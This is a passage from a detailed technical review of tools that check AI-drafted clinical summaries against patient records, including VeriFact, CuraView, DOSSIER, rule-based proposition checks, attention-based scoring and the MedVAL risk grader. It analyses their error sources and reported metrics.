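VeriFact also does poorly at distinguishing the two negative labels. It tends to choose Not Supported where clinicians choose Not Addressed. One of its best configurations labeled no AI-written sentences Not Addressed, so its detection rate for that label was zero. Merging the labels raises agreement on human-written text by 12 to 14 points. The distinction matters to clinicians, though, because they might correct a contradicted claim from the record but would need to ask the patient or a colleague about one the record doesn't mention.

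The reference labels are least certain for these statements. Clinicians agreed about possible Not Supported labels just as rarely on sentences and human-written text (31% to 33%) as on AI-written claims. Some of VeriFact's apparent mistakes will be cases where two clinicians outvoted a third who was right.

### Errors in splitting

Clinicians often write in fragments, instructions and questions, which a sentence splitter handles badly. Of the sentences taken from human-written summaries, 19.8% contained no checkable statement. When Llama rewrote the same summaries as claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

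Rewriting can also introduce errors, though. One AI-written summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, then reported that they showed no evidence of an acute heart or lung problem, endocarditis or orbital cellulitis. Llama turned part of this into the claim that the echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. Four tests and three findings make twelve possible pairs, most of which are not what the summary meant. If a checker flags such a claim, the clinician still has to look it up, even though the error came from splitting the text into claims.

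Splitting errors can also affect the record. The instructions for extracting claims allow hypotheses in the text to count as claims. If a doctor wrote that a patient might have pneumonia and the splitter dropped the "might", VeriFact would store the pneumonia as a fact. A later draft that stated the diagnosis firmly would then appear supported.

Language models also differ in how well they split notes into facts. For *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had several models split 2,168 clinical notes of four types from three hospital systems. They then made 987,266 pairs of texts and extracted facts to test whether one entailed the other. Google's Gemini generated relevant and accurate facts, while Llama-3 generated fewer facts and was inconsistent. VeriFact's splitter is also a Llama model, though possibly a different version.

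When a splitter produces too few claims, the omissions are especially hard to notice. If the splitter leaves out a false statement from the draft, no later step can flag that statement, and the draft's score may even improve. If it leaves out a line of the record, a true claim may lose its only support. When two checkers use different splitters, a difference in their results may therefore come partly from the splitters.

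Clinicians agree more often on claims than on sentences, whereas VeriFact's best results are on sentences. The difference may be partly due to how much evidence the judge received, since 50 sentences from the record contain about as much information as 110 claims. But that doesn't seem to explain all of it, because VeriFact still reached 91.6% with 25 sentences, roughly the equivalent of 55 claims, compared with 88.8% with 50 claims.

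### Missed evidence

The number of facts retrieved had the largest effect on VeriFact's performance. The figures below are for AI-written text, with VeriFact searching the whole record, reranking the results and listing the facts in date order.

| Facts given to the judge | Agreement on claims | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| 25 | 85.3% | 91.6% |
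| 50 | 88.8% | 92.1% |

Every row uses the same draft and judge. With five facts, the judge often lacked the evidence that clinicians had found, and many sound claims looked like hallucinations. Agreement on claims was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed.

Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current admission's notes, even though Llama had written the summaries from those notes alone. With 50 facts, agreement on claims rose from 83.6% to 88.8%. Older notes may state a patient's medical history more plainly, which would make it easier to find.

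These records were fairly short. The median patient had 25 notes, and a typical note had about 375 words, for a total of roughly 9,400 words. Current language models can read that much at once, so a hospital could skip the search for such a patient and give the judge the whole record. Many patients' records are far longer. MIMIC-III contains intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports, but it lacks notes from outpatient visits and ordinary wards. In a complete record, more lines would compete with the relevant one for the 50 places.

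Even when the search succeeds, the judge can misread the evidence. One claim was that a patient's altered mental state resulted from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The search found a nurse's note that he had taken the wrong drug, along with doctors' notes attributing his mental state to an infection. The judge marked the claim Not Supported when the seven facts it was given were sorted by relevance, but Supported when they were sorted by date, citing the nurse's note. The second verdict is wrong because that note supports the mix-up but not its effect on the patient.

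Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was insensitive to the order of the facts, because no format was consistently better. This is roughly true on average, but verdicts that flip in opposite directions can cancel each other out. A hospital could run the judge on several orderings and send any claim with conflicting verdicts to a clinician, though this would take more computing.

### Errors and gaps in the record

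VeriFact treats the patient's record as true, so it can accept a claim that a later note has corrected. For example, if an old note lists a penicillin allergy for Mr Hale and a newer one records a test ruling it out, VeriFact might still accept the claim that he is allergic.

Dates would help the judge spot outdated facts, but VeriFact doesn't always provide them. Its best result in the preprint, 92.7%, came from a format that shows each fact's relevance score and note type but not its date. If both of Mr Hale's notes reached the judge in this format, it would have two conflicting facts and no way to tell which was newer. This might not lower VeriFact's score on the test, because most claims in the sample are supported whichever note the judge relies on.

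Copied text makes the problem worse. VeriFact removes exact duplicates before the judge reads the facts, but a copy with one changed word stays in. Several versions of the same mistake could then look like independent confirmation and take the place of a correction among the facts the judge reads.

The opposite problem occurs when a statement is true but missing from the available notes. This explains much of VeriFact's lower agreement on human-written summaries, whose writers also drew on other notes and on conversations. The same problem arises when a patient is new to a hospital, since almost any statement about earlier illnesses will lack support until the old records arrive.

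This matters in ordinary use because clinicians are supposed to edit AI drafts. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% as a clinician adds information. A hospital can avoid some of these false alarms by running the checker before the clinician edits the draft, but any errors the clinician then introduces would go unchecked.

VeriFact also reads only notes, not the tables of test results and prescriptions that some other checkers query, and it cannot detect omissions. CAP Today's news round-up *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* lists further limits acknowledged in the *NEJM AI* paper: the AI summaries all came from one model and one writing procedure, the prompts were fixed, and the study covered discharge summaries from a single dataset. In the preprint, Llama wrote the summaries, split them and judged them, so the writer and the judge may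 share blind spots. The published study also tested judges from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

### A graph in place of a list: CuraView

VeriFact looks for facts that resemble the claim, so it may miss relevant evidence that doesn't resemble it. If the claim is that a patient should continue amoxicillin, a similarity search will readily find other mentions of amoxicillin but may miss a line about a penicillin allergy.

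In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by turning each patient's record into a knowledge graph, a network of items and the relations between them. The items include diagnoses, drugs, symptoms and test results, and the relations include "prescribed" and "contraindicated with". For each sentence in a draft, CuraView finds the 20 most relevant items and adds everything directly linked to them. If the graph links amoxicillin to the allergy, the judge will see both.

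The judge then grades the sentence from E1 to E4. E1 means explicit support, and E2 means indirect support, such as long-term use of a diabetes drug as evidence of diabetes. E3 means no support, and E4 means that the record contradicts the sentence. E4 covers only contradictions, while VeriFact's Not Supported label also includes partial support.

Building the graph also involves splitting up the record, and this can go wrong too. With standard instructions, one patient's record produced 240 items in seven disconnected pieces, and the patient appeared as three separate people. A search that follows links could not have reached evidence in a disconnected piece. Instructions written for medical records instead produced 58 items in one connected graph.

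Ye and colleagues tested CuraView on hospital courses from another public dataset, in which a language model had planted errors such as a changed aspirin dose or a reversed diagnosis. They trained and tuned the judge on 200 patients and tested it on 1,103 sentences covering 50 patients. The trained judge detected 90.9% of contradictions with a precision of 76.5%, for an F1 of 0.831.

The CuraView paper compares this result with that of a conventional search, which had an F1 of 0.639, and argues that the comparison isolates the graph's contribution. But the two systems used different judges, and only CuraView's was trained on planted errors. Results for the other judges allow a closer comparison. The table counts both contradicted and unsupported sentences as errors.

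| Judge | Evidence | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Plus | Conventional search | 83.9% | 51.6% | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-Plus | Graph | 83.3% | 54.4% | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | Graph | 74.9% | 80.8% | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | Graph | 83.5% | 81.2% | 0.823 |

With the same judge, switching from conventional search to the graph raised F1 by only 0.019. Changing the judge and then training it added 0.165. The first two rows may differ in their prompts and scoring, so the small gain might not come from the graph. These results don't show much overall benefit from the graph, though it could still help with claims that depend on several parts of the record.

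The labels also favour a trained judge, because the same process planted the errors in the training and test sentences, and the judge could learn what those errors look like. Ye and colleagues compared a sample of the labels with manual review and found about 97% agreement. That supports the labels' accuracy but doesn't show that errors in real drafts resemble the planted ones.

CuraView also treats every sentence that the model left unchanged as correct. Those sentences come from clinicians' summaries, and VeriFact's annotators found that such summaries contain many statements that the available notes don't support. Some of CuraView's false alarms may therefore be sentences that the record really doesn't support.

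Finally, planted errors are much more common than real ones. CuraView's error generator rewrites 40% of sentences by default. If 40% of the test sentences contained errors, the trained judge's results would imply a false-alarm rate of about 13%. At the 1.47% hallucination rate that the CREOLA doctors found, only about one flag in eleven would then be correct.

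## Checking without an AI judge: database queries, rules and attention

VeriFact and CuraView both use a language model to judge claims, but many claims in a draft can be checked without one. Hospitals store vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses in database tables, and ordinary software can compare a number in a draft with a number in a table.

### Turning a claim into a query: DOSSIER

*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference, describes a system developed largely at Amazon. The system checks claims against four tables, which hold a patient's admission diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, and drugs and fluids. Its best results came from Claude 2, a language model from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still a clear example of the approach.

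1. Two taggers find the medical terms in the claim and link them to codes in a public vocabulary. One tagger is a program called MedCAT and the other uses a language model. "Blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" get the same code.
2. A language model receives the claim, the codes and the tables' column names. It writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. It also gives a range for the number of matching rows and the verdict that applies if the count falls within it.
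3. The hospital's computer runs the query on the patient's tables and on a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts such as "warfarin is a blood thinner".
4. The system counts the rows and returns True, False or Not Enough Information, with the rows as evidence.

The language model receives the claim but never the patient's tables. Zhang and colleagues present withholding the tables as a privacy protection, but a claim from a real discharge summary is itself patient information.

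Suppose a hospital admits Mr Hale and his summary later states that his potassium stayed below 5 after the first day. The laboratory table, slightly simplified, contains these rows:

| Hours since admission | Test | Value (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Potassium | 5.6 |
| 31 | Potassium | 4.6 |
| 55 | Potassium | 5.2 |
| 79 | Potassium | 4.4 |

A suitable query looks for exceptions to the claim:

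```sql
SELECT *
FROM Lab
JOIN Global_KG ON Lab.CUI = Global_KG.Subject_CUI
WHERE Global_KG.Predicate = 'ISA'
  AND Global_KG.Object_CUI = 'POTASSIUM_TEST'
  AND Lab.t > 24
  AND Lab.Value >= 5
```

Here `POTASSIUM_TEST` stands in for the real code, and the join finds every test that the graph lists as a kind of potassium test. The language model should set the range to one or more rows and the verdict to False. The query finds the reading of 5.2 at hour 55, so the claim is false. A clinician can read that row without knowing SQL.

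If the query finds *n* rows, the range runs from *l* to *u*, and *p* is the verdict for a count within it, the result is

$$\hat{Y} = \begin{cases} \text{Not Enough Information} & \text{if } n = 0 \\ p & \text{if } n \geq 1 \text{ and } l \leq n \leq u \\ \text{not } p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line causes a problem. Suppose the reading at hour 55 had been 4.8. Every reading after the first day would then be below 5, but the query would find no rows and the system would answer Not Enough Information. A query for readings below 5 doesn't help, because a single such reading would make the claim look true. The model could instead write a query that returns the readings only if all of them are below 5, but then one high reading would produce no rows. A query of this kind can confirm or refute a claim that something never happened, but can't easily do both.

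The caution makes sense for drugs, since staff may have given a dose that nobody recorded. It is less helpful for discharge summaries, which often contain statements such as "no further fever".

### How accurate the queries were

Zhang and colleagues made 4,250 claims about 100 intensive care stays by filling 20 templates with random drugs, tests and thresholds. They wrote a correct query for each template by hand and used its result as the answer. The answer was Not Enough Information for about 50% of the claims, True for 40% and False for 10%.

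With Claude 2, DOSSIER was right on 78.6% of claims. Four open language models that read the patient's data directly scored between 33% and 47%, which is worse than answering "Not Enough Information" every time. Those models were small (at most 13 billion parameters), so the comparison doesn't show that queries would beat a strong model reading the same rows.

Overall accuracy is also a weak measure of how well a system catches hallucinations when only one claim in ten is false. The results for the hardest claims, which need two tables and the knowledge graph, are more informative. DOSSIER gave a definite verdict on 28.7% of them, and 85.1% of those verdicts were right. But it settled only about half of the claims that could be settled from the tables. It labelled most of the rest Not Enough Information, so a clinician would have to look them up.

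Zhang and colleagues traced the causes of 50 errors. The medical vocabulary was at fault in 58% of them. For example, the taggers linked "Penicillin-containing product" to an allergy to penicillin, and the model confused amylase the substance with amylase the blood test. Faulty query logic, such as "at least" in place of "less than", caused another 22%.

The templates also produced some odd claims, such as that a patient "was not given a Phytochemical at least 3 times". When Claude 2 reworded the claims in a clinician's style, accuracy on the 500 most realistic ones fell from 79.4% to 73.8%. Sentences from real drafts probably vary more than these claims.

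### Queries on real notes

Two studies of clinician-written notes give a better idea of what tables can verify. In the first, *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared 4,101 items, such as test results and drugs, from 105 notes with the patients' tables and found that 28% were inconsistent. *EHRCon* avoids the word "false" because the table can be wrong as well as the note.

Of the discrepancies, 56% involved time. About a third of all discrepancies were time differences of exactly one hour, possibly because of the record software. A strict query would flag every one of these, though most probably don't matter to the patient.

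CheckEHR, the system in this study, also writes SQL queries. With GPT-3.5, it found and correctly classified 61% of the items. The main test excluded vague statements such as "BP was stable" because a table might record stability as a word or only as a series of numbers.

In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, the same group (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presented a second dataset of 8,042 labelled items, which also covers interpretations, trends and relations between events. The numbers and average lengths of the notes exactly match those in the first study, so both studies appear to use the same 105 notes. If so, the first study, which checked only values and simple events, covered about half of the items that can be checked against the tables.

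Their new system, EHR-Inspector, gives a language model tools for searching the tables and lets it decide whether the note agrees with them. This means relying on an AI judge again, but it handles the harder statements better. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found and correctly classified 77% of the items in discharge summaries, compared with 49% for CheckEHR using the same model. Another language model did the scoring, and these figures use its more lenient standard. EHR-Inspector's most common error was reaching a verdict before collecting enough evidence.

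### Rules for small propositions

A check can also avoid generative models. The simplest version compares medical concepts. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* uses MedCAT, one of DOSSIER's taggers, to flag concepts in a summary that have no match in the source. In Mr Hale's first draft, this check would flag the smoking. Matching concepts alone would miss the false allergy, because the draft and the source both mention an allergy to penicillin.

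Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, use more detailed rules. Their software splits the draft and the record into propositions with four parts: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. "Amoxicillin 500 mg on day 2" becomes (amoxicillin, dosage, 500 mg, day 2). The software pairs each proposition in the draft with the most similar one in the record, then applies six checks:

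- Negation: one text affirms what the other denies.
- Numbers: the values or units differ.
- Time: events occur in a different order.
- Exclusivity: the draft combines incompatible states, such as taking nothing by mouth and eating normally.
- Implication: the draft mentions a condition but not something that should accompany it, such as antibiotics for pneumonia.
- Presence: the draft leaves out an important event in the record.

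A proposition that fails any check is labelled Not Supported. The same input always gives the same result, and every flag comes with a reason. The negation check would catch the error about Mr Hale's allergy. However, his draft mentions pneumonia but leaves out the amoxicillin, so the implication check would mark the pneumonia as unsupported when the fault is the omission.

Zeba and colleagues tested the rules on 3,786 propositions from 104 AI-written summaries. They report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, but these figures describe how well the system recognises supported statements. The published counts can be rearranged to show how well it finds unsupported ones:

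| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 656 | 288 | 944 |
| Supported | 502 | 2,340 | 2,842 |

The detection rate is 69%, the false-alarm rate is 18%, and 57% of the flags are correct. Overall accuracy is 79.1%, only four points higher than a program that flags nothing would get.

Even these results are hard to rely on, because parts of the paper contradict each other. Two clinicians rated 65 of the 104 summaries as fully supported. The other 39 would therefore have to contain all 944 unsupported propositions, or about 24 each, although the average summary has only 36 propositions in total. Yet the clinicians gave 32 of those 39 the second-highest score for accuracy.

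The results of removing one check at a time are also puzzling. Removing a check gives a proposition one less way to fail, so the share of supported propositions that pass can only rise or stay the same. The paper reports that this share fell every time, for example from 82% to 66% without the number check. The paper's description of either the rules or the tests must be incomplete.

Zeba and colleagues also claim a slight advantage over DOSSIER, 79.1% to 78.6%. The two systems judged different claims and chose from different sets of labels, so this comparison means very little.

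### Scoring a sentence by the model's attention

Queries and rules examine the finished text. *From Attribution to Abstention* uses information from inside the model while it writes. For each new token, a language model computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes. The paper's system, ClinTrace, turns these weights into a score for each sentence of the summary:

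1. It splits the source into sentences.
2. For each token in the summary, it averages the attention weights across all parts of the model.
3. It adds up the averaged weights within each source sentence and keeps the largest total.
4. It combines these totals over the tokens in the summary sentence, for example by taking their mean.

In the version that uses the mean, the score is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\,\max_{S}\,\sum_{i \in S}\bar{a}_t(i)$$

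where *T* is the set of tokens in the summary sentence, *S* is a source sentence, and *ā*ₜ(*i*) is the average weight that token *t* gives to source token *i*. If a token gives total weights of 0.004, 0.025 and 0.003 to three source sentences, it contributes 0.025. A low score means that no source sentence received much weight, which ClinTrace treats as a sign of hallucination.

The test covered summaries of radiology reports and of consultations between doctors and patients. The AUC depended heavily on which model had written the summaries:

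| Model | AUC, attention | AUC, text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, trained on medical data | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-8B, general-purpose | 0.586 | 0.697 |

The last column comes from a small separate model that measures how closely each summary sentence resembles its nearest source sentence. This method doesn't require access to the model that wrote the summary, and it does about as well as attention for HuatuoGPT and much better for Qwen3. The attention result for Qwen3 uses the best of six ways of combining the token scores. Taking the mean instead gave an AUC of 0.518, barely above chance.

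The paper attributes HuatuoGPT's better result to its medical training. That is possible, but one model of each kind is too few to tell.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, produced the reference labels, marking about 38% of the sentences as partly or wholly unsupported. The paper reports a manual check of 100 sentences but not the rate of agreement.

For HuatuoGPT, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences raised the share of faithful ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. By the paper's counts, about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences were unfaithful, but these were only 43% of all the unfaithful sentences. More than a quarter of the remaining sentences were still unfaithful.

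A sentence's position in the summary may explain some of the signal in its attention score. The paper notes that scores tend to fall as a summary goes on. In one example, a summary's four sentences scored 0.027, 0.023, 0.020 and 0.016, and only the last was wholly invented. The paper doesn't compare attention with simply flagging the last sentences, so it is unclear how much attention improves on that method.

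Attention can also miss merged findings. A radiology report described a right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that had decreased and a left one that was unchanged. The summary merged them as "stable or decreased" and scored 0.022, the same as a correct sentence about the heart. Mr Hale's false allergy could also score well, because the model might give a lot of weight to the right sentence and still drop the "no". *AgenticSum* also computes an attention score, but adds a separate entailment check because attention doesn't directly show that the source supports a claim.

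### Which claims each method can settle

| Claim | Query on tables | Rules on propositions | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium was 5.2 on day three | Yes, if the table has the result | Yes, if the software pairs the right statements | Can point to the source, but can't confirm the number |
| He received a blood thinner | Yes, with a list of drug classes | Yes, with a suitable vocabulary | Can point to a likely source |
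| His blood pressure was stable | Only with a definition of "stable" | Only with a rule for "stable" | Can point to the readings |
| Septic shock led to his intubation | Both events and their order, but not the cause | Both events and their order, but not the cause | Can point to either event |
| He will see a cardiologist in two weeks | Rarely, since the tables mostly cover this stay | Only if the record states the plan | Can point to the plan, if there is one |

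A query or rule is the better choice for checking numbers, dates and drug names, because it gives a definite answer along with the evidence. Causes are much harder to check this way. VeriFact caught an invented claim that a patient was intubated because of septic shock. A query that looked only for septic shock and intubation would have passed that claim, since the patient had both. Zeba and colleagues leave causal reasoning to future work.

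Statements about plans and past history cause false alarms if a checker searches for them in tables that cover only the current stay. EHR-Inspector removes these statements before checking. Without that step, its precision fell from 72% to 63%. A clinician or an LLM judge still needs to check the removed statements against the notes.

Attention can score a sentence on any subject, but this requires access to the model's internal weights. Companies that offer their models only as an online service generally don't provide that access. The score also applies only to the sentence as the model wrote it, not to a version a clinician has edited.

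## Training a checker to grade risk: MedVAL

The automatic checkers described so far don't grade how serious an error is. In a VeriFact score, a wrong appointment date and a false drug allergy each count as one unsupported claim. MedVAL, a method from Stanford University, trains a language model to compare a whole draft with its source and assign one of four risk levels, based on the harm its errors could cause the patient. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, a test set called MedVAL-Bench and MedVAL-4B, a small trained model that anyone can download.

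A model could learn to grade from drafts graded by physicians, but these are scarce. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours producing the labels for VeriFact's test alone. MedVAL uses physician grades only for its test set. For training, it has a language model damage text to a chosen degree. The researchers know how much damage they requested, so each damaged text comes with a provisional grade.

### The four risk levels

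The last column applies the levels to Mr Hale's note.

| Level | Requested damage | Possible effect of the errors | Action | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no risk | 0 | None on understanding, decisions or safety | No expert review needed | Fever and cough for two days |
| 2, low risk | 0.33 | Unlikely to influence decisions | Expert review optional | Fever and cough for three days |
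| 3, moderate risk | 0.67 | Could plausibly affect interpretation or decisions | Expert review required | Amoxicillin 500 mg twice a day |
| 4, high risk | 1 | Could lead to wrong or unsafe decisions | Expert rewrite required | Known allergy to penicillin |

Levels 1 and 2 count as safe and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe. An expert has to read a draft only if it is graded level 3 or 4.

The model also lists the errors behind its grade, in three main categories:

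- Hallucinations: fabricated claims, wrong details, false comparisons, misleading reasoning, and recommendations that go beyond the source.
- Omissions: missing claims, missing comparisons over time, and missing context.
- Certainty misalignments: overstated or understated urgency, severity or confidence.

Unlike VeriFact, MedVAL can detect omissions, but it counts errors of any kind only if they matter clinically. *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the findings of an X-ray report include "No pleural effusion" but the model's summary reports a small effusion. The physician labelled this a fabricated claim at risk level 4.

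### From damaged text to a trained checker

The training data start from 2,000 inputs, 500 for each of four tasks: answering questions about medication, condensing a patient's message into one question, summarising the findings of a chest X-ray, and rewriting those findings in plain language.

1. **Generation.** Each input gets a clean text, which is an expert's version if the dataset has one and otherwise the work of OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o then writes a second version, with instructions to include errors at one of the four levels, chosen at random.
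2. **Filtering.** GPT-4o grades both versions against the input. A formula scores how well the grades match the request, and the researchers discard pairs with low scores.
3. **Fine-tuning.** Another model, the student, trains on the remaining texts until it gives similar grades.

If δ is the requested damage, *c* the grade of the clean text and *d* the grade of the damaged one, all between 0 and 1, the consistency score is

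$$M = 1 - \frac{c^2 + (d-\delta)^2 + (d-c-\delta)^2}{6}$$

The first squared term penalises a bad grade for the clean text. The second penalises a grade for the damaged text that differs from the requested damage, and the third penalises a gap between the two grades that differs from it. In the worst case, the request is for maximum damage and the grader gives the clean text the worst grade and the damaged text the best, so *c* = 1 and *d* = 0. The terms are then 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6, so dividing by 6 keeps the score between 0 and 1.

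Suppose the requested damage is 0.67, and GPT-4o grades the clean text 0 and the damaged text 0.33. The first term is 0 and the other two are each 0.34², or about 0.116, so the score is 1 − 0.231/6, or about 0.96.

Aali and colleagues kept pairs that scored at least 0.9, so this one stays. With four possible grades, a pair passes if the clean text's grade is right and the damaged text's grade is at most one level off. It also passes if the clean text is graded one level too high and the damaged text's grade is either right or one level too high. A pair fails if either grade is two levels off. The filter kept 1,131 of the 2,000 examples.

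The student learns the grade GPT-4o gave, not the level the researchers requested. In the worked case, it learns that the damaged text is low risk and that review is optional, although the researchers requested text that requires review. GPT-4o's grade may well be the better label, because the generator often fails to produce the requested damage. About a quarter of the requests for the test set were for undamaged text, but physicians graded 37% of the outputs as no risk. When GPT-4o's grade is wrong, however, the student can learn to misjudge whether a text requires review, which is the most important distinction.

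### What training changed

The test set has 840 outputs from six tasks. Three tasks also appear in the training data, and three are new: simplifying the conclusions of radiology reports, translating hospital courses into Spanish, and turning consultations into an assessment and plan. A language model wrote the outputs and was asked to degrade them by randomly chosen amounts. Twelve physicians, who didn't know about these requests, graded the outputs and judged 44% of them unsafe.

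Aali and colleagues tested ten models and trained five of them. Training raised the five models' average F1 from 66.2% to 82.8% for classifying text as safe or unsafe, and from 36.7% to 51.0% for assigning one of four risk levels. The four-level figure is a macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each level so that rare levels count as much as common ones.

The paper defines sensitivity as the share of unsafe outputs that a model detects, but its accuracy figures fit the physicians' grades only if sensitivity is the share of safe outputs that a model passes. On that reading, the F1 scores of 66.2% and 82.8% measure how well a model recognises safe outputs, and a program that passed everything would score 71%. The table uses the same reading to convert the published rates.

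| Model | Detection rate, before and after training | False-alarm rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% → 56% | 91% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 79% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen3-4B (MedVAL-4B) | 64% → 75% | 14% → 16% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 81% → 83% | 22% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 91% | 17% → 21% |

Llama-3.2-3B accounts for nearly four-fifths of the rise in the five models' average published F1. Before training, it labelled almost every output unsafe. Afterwards, it raised few false alarms but missed 44% of the unsafe outputs, and its published F1 rose from 15.3% to 80.9%. If F1 is instead calculated for detecting unsafe outputs, the five-model average rises from about 71% to 77%, a much smaller improvement.

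GPT-4o hardly benefited on this task. It detected more unsafe outputs but also raised more false alarms, and the difference between the two rates stayed at 0.70. Its four-level F1 rose from 54.5% to 58.7%, the highest in the study, though its gains at individual risk levels were not statistically significant.

The smaller models gained mostly by copying GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B's four-level F1 was 42.8% before training, 51.1% after training on all of GPT-4o's grades, and 52.7% after training on the filtered ones. When Qwen3-4B produced and graded its own training data, it reached only 43.3%, even with filtering. Filtering made a bigger difference for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 33.4% without it and 42.9% with it.

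Aali and colleagues also report that F1 improved by an average of 84% on the three new tasks. This is an average of percentage changes, and most of it comes from the two Llama models, which started from very low scores. The other three models improved by about 10% on average. MedVAL-4B's F1 fell from 55.2% to 49.0% on checking notes written from consultations, the task closest to an AI scribe's.

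### Using the grades on real drafts

If 50 of 1,000 real drafts were unsafe, the rates in the table above imply that MedVAL-4B would flag 38 of them along with 153 safe drafts. About one flag in five would be correct.

The other 12 unsafe drafts would go through with a grade that makes expert review optional or unnecessary. A miss can therefore do more harm than in a system that only highlights doubtful claims in a draft a clinician reads anyway. MedVAL has no way to keep the share of missed errors below a limit the hospital chooses.

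Researchers have also begun to use MedVAL to evaluate AI systems. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) reports the percentage of a system's outputs that MedVAL grades as risk-free, using 100 samples for each of three writing tasks. This percentage may help rank systems, but it can misstate how often their outputs are unsafe. In the example above, MedVAL-4B would grade 19% of the drafts as unsafe when only 5% are.

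### The comparison with one physician

Aali and colleagues report that GPT-4o performed no worse than a single physician. They used the 90 outputs that more than one physician had graded, 15 from each task, and took the majority grade as the reference. For each output, they picked one physician's grade at random to represent a single expert. They then subtracted the expert's F1 from the model's.

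A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. Aali and colleagues set the margin at 0.05, which they consider clinically negligible. They resampled the 90 outputs 10,000 times to estimate how much the difference between the methods varied, and required its lower 95% confidence bound to stay above −0.05. GPT-4o passed (p < 0.001).

This result is surprisingly strong. The expert's own grade helps determine the reference, which should give the expert an advantage, yet with only 90 outputs, a p-value that low probably means GPT-4o outscored the expert. The paper reports neither F1 score, so readers can't check this. It also doesn't specify whether the test used two grades or four, or how disagreements were settled on tasks that only two physicians graded. The comparison did not include MedVAL-4B.

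Results on the safe-or-unsafe decision suggest a more modest conclusion, that trained GPT-4o comes fairly close to the physicians' agreement with one another and MedVAL-4B, which a hospital could run itself, is further behind. The physicians' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.754. GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians, also corrected for chance, is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.69, and MedVAL-4B's is about 0.59. The paper considers the physicians' alpha comparable to the best models' accuracy of over 80%, but accuracy is not corrected for chance.

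An F1 margin also treats all mistakes alike. A model could miss more false allergies than a physician and still score within 0.05 of the physician's F1, if it offset those misses with fewer unnecessary flags.

### Planted errors and shared blind spots

Like CuraView's judge, MedVAL's students may have learned what planted errors look like. Aali and colleagues reply that physicians supplied all the test labels and that performance also improved on tasks outside the training data. But the outputs for those tasks came from the same damage instructions, so they contained the same kind of error as the training data.

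The test outputs do contain some natural errors, ones the model made without being asked. Roughly 210 of the 840 outputs were written without a request to add errors, and results on those would better show how MedVAL handles natural errors, but the paper doesn't report them separately. Planted errors also tend to come in groups. Outputs that physicians graded as high risk had 3.24 errors on average, and a checker may need to notice only one of them to flag the output. By comparison, the visit notes in the CREOLA study averaged 0.42 hallucinations each.

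The paper includes one test on errors from another source, the *MEDEC* benchmark by Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues. It provides clinical notes with errors in diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy or the organism that caused an infection. MedVAL training raised accuracy on MEDEC from 58.0% to 63.3% for GPT-4o, which is encouraging, but only from 53.3% to 54.4% for GPT-4o Mini, a negligible gain. MEDEC also tests a different skill, judging whether a note is medically correct rather than whether it agrees with a source.

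The filter can miss GPT-4o's mistakes because GPT-4o both damaged the texts and graded them. A high consistency score shows only that its grades matched the changes it was asked to make. Suppose GPT-4o is asked for harmless changes and turns Mr Hale's "no known allergy to penicillin" into "no known drug allergies", which claims more than the doctor wrote. If it then grades the change as harmless, the pair passes the filter and the student is trained to treat such changes as safe.

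If GPT-4o plants a dangerous error and then grades the text as no risk, the filter discards the pair. This keeps a wrong label out of the student's training data, but it also removes the errors that GPT-4o finds hardest to detect. After training, none of the four smaller models beat GPT-4o without that training, in four-level F1 or in accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe decision. They may have inherited GPT-4o's limits, but their size could also explain the result.

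### Medication questions without a source

In one of the six tasks, a model answers a patient's question about a drug, and the only source is the question, which averages ten tokens. One patient asked when skin redness starts on fluorouracil, a treatment for abnormal skin cells. The model answered that it typically starts within two to four days. A physician graded the answer as moderate risk because the question did not support that timing.

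By that standard, almost any useful answer is a fabrication. Before training, GPT-4o graded this answer as no risk; afterwards it gave the physician's grade and much the same reason. The change counts as an improvement, but it may only show that GPT-4o had learned to compare the answer with the question, and it isn't evidence that the timing is medically wrong.

Aali and colleagues acknowledge that the question often lacks the necessary information, and say they wanted to see whether models could use their own medical knowledge instead. The task therefore tests truth rather than faithfulness. It accounts for 135 of the 840 outputs, and trained GPT-4o got its best score, 69.5%, on it, so the overall result overstates how well the model would check drafts against a record.

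### Four levels and newer models

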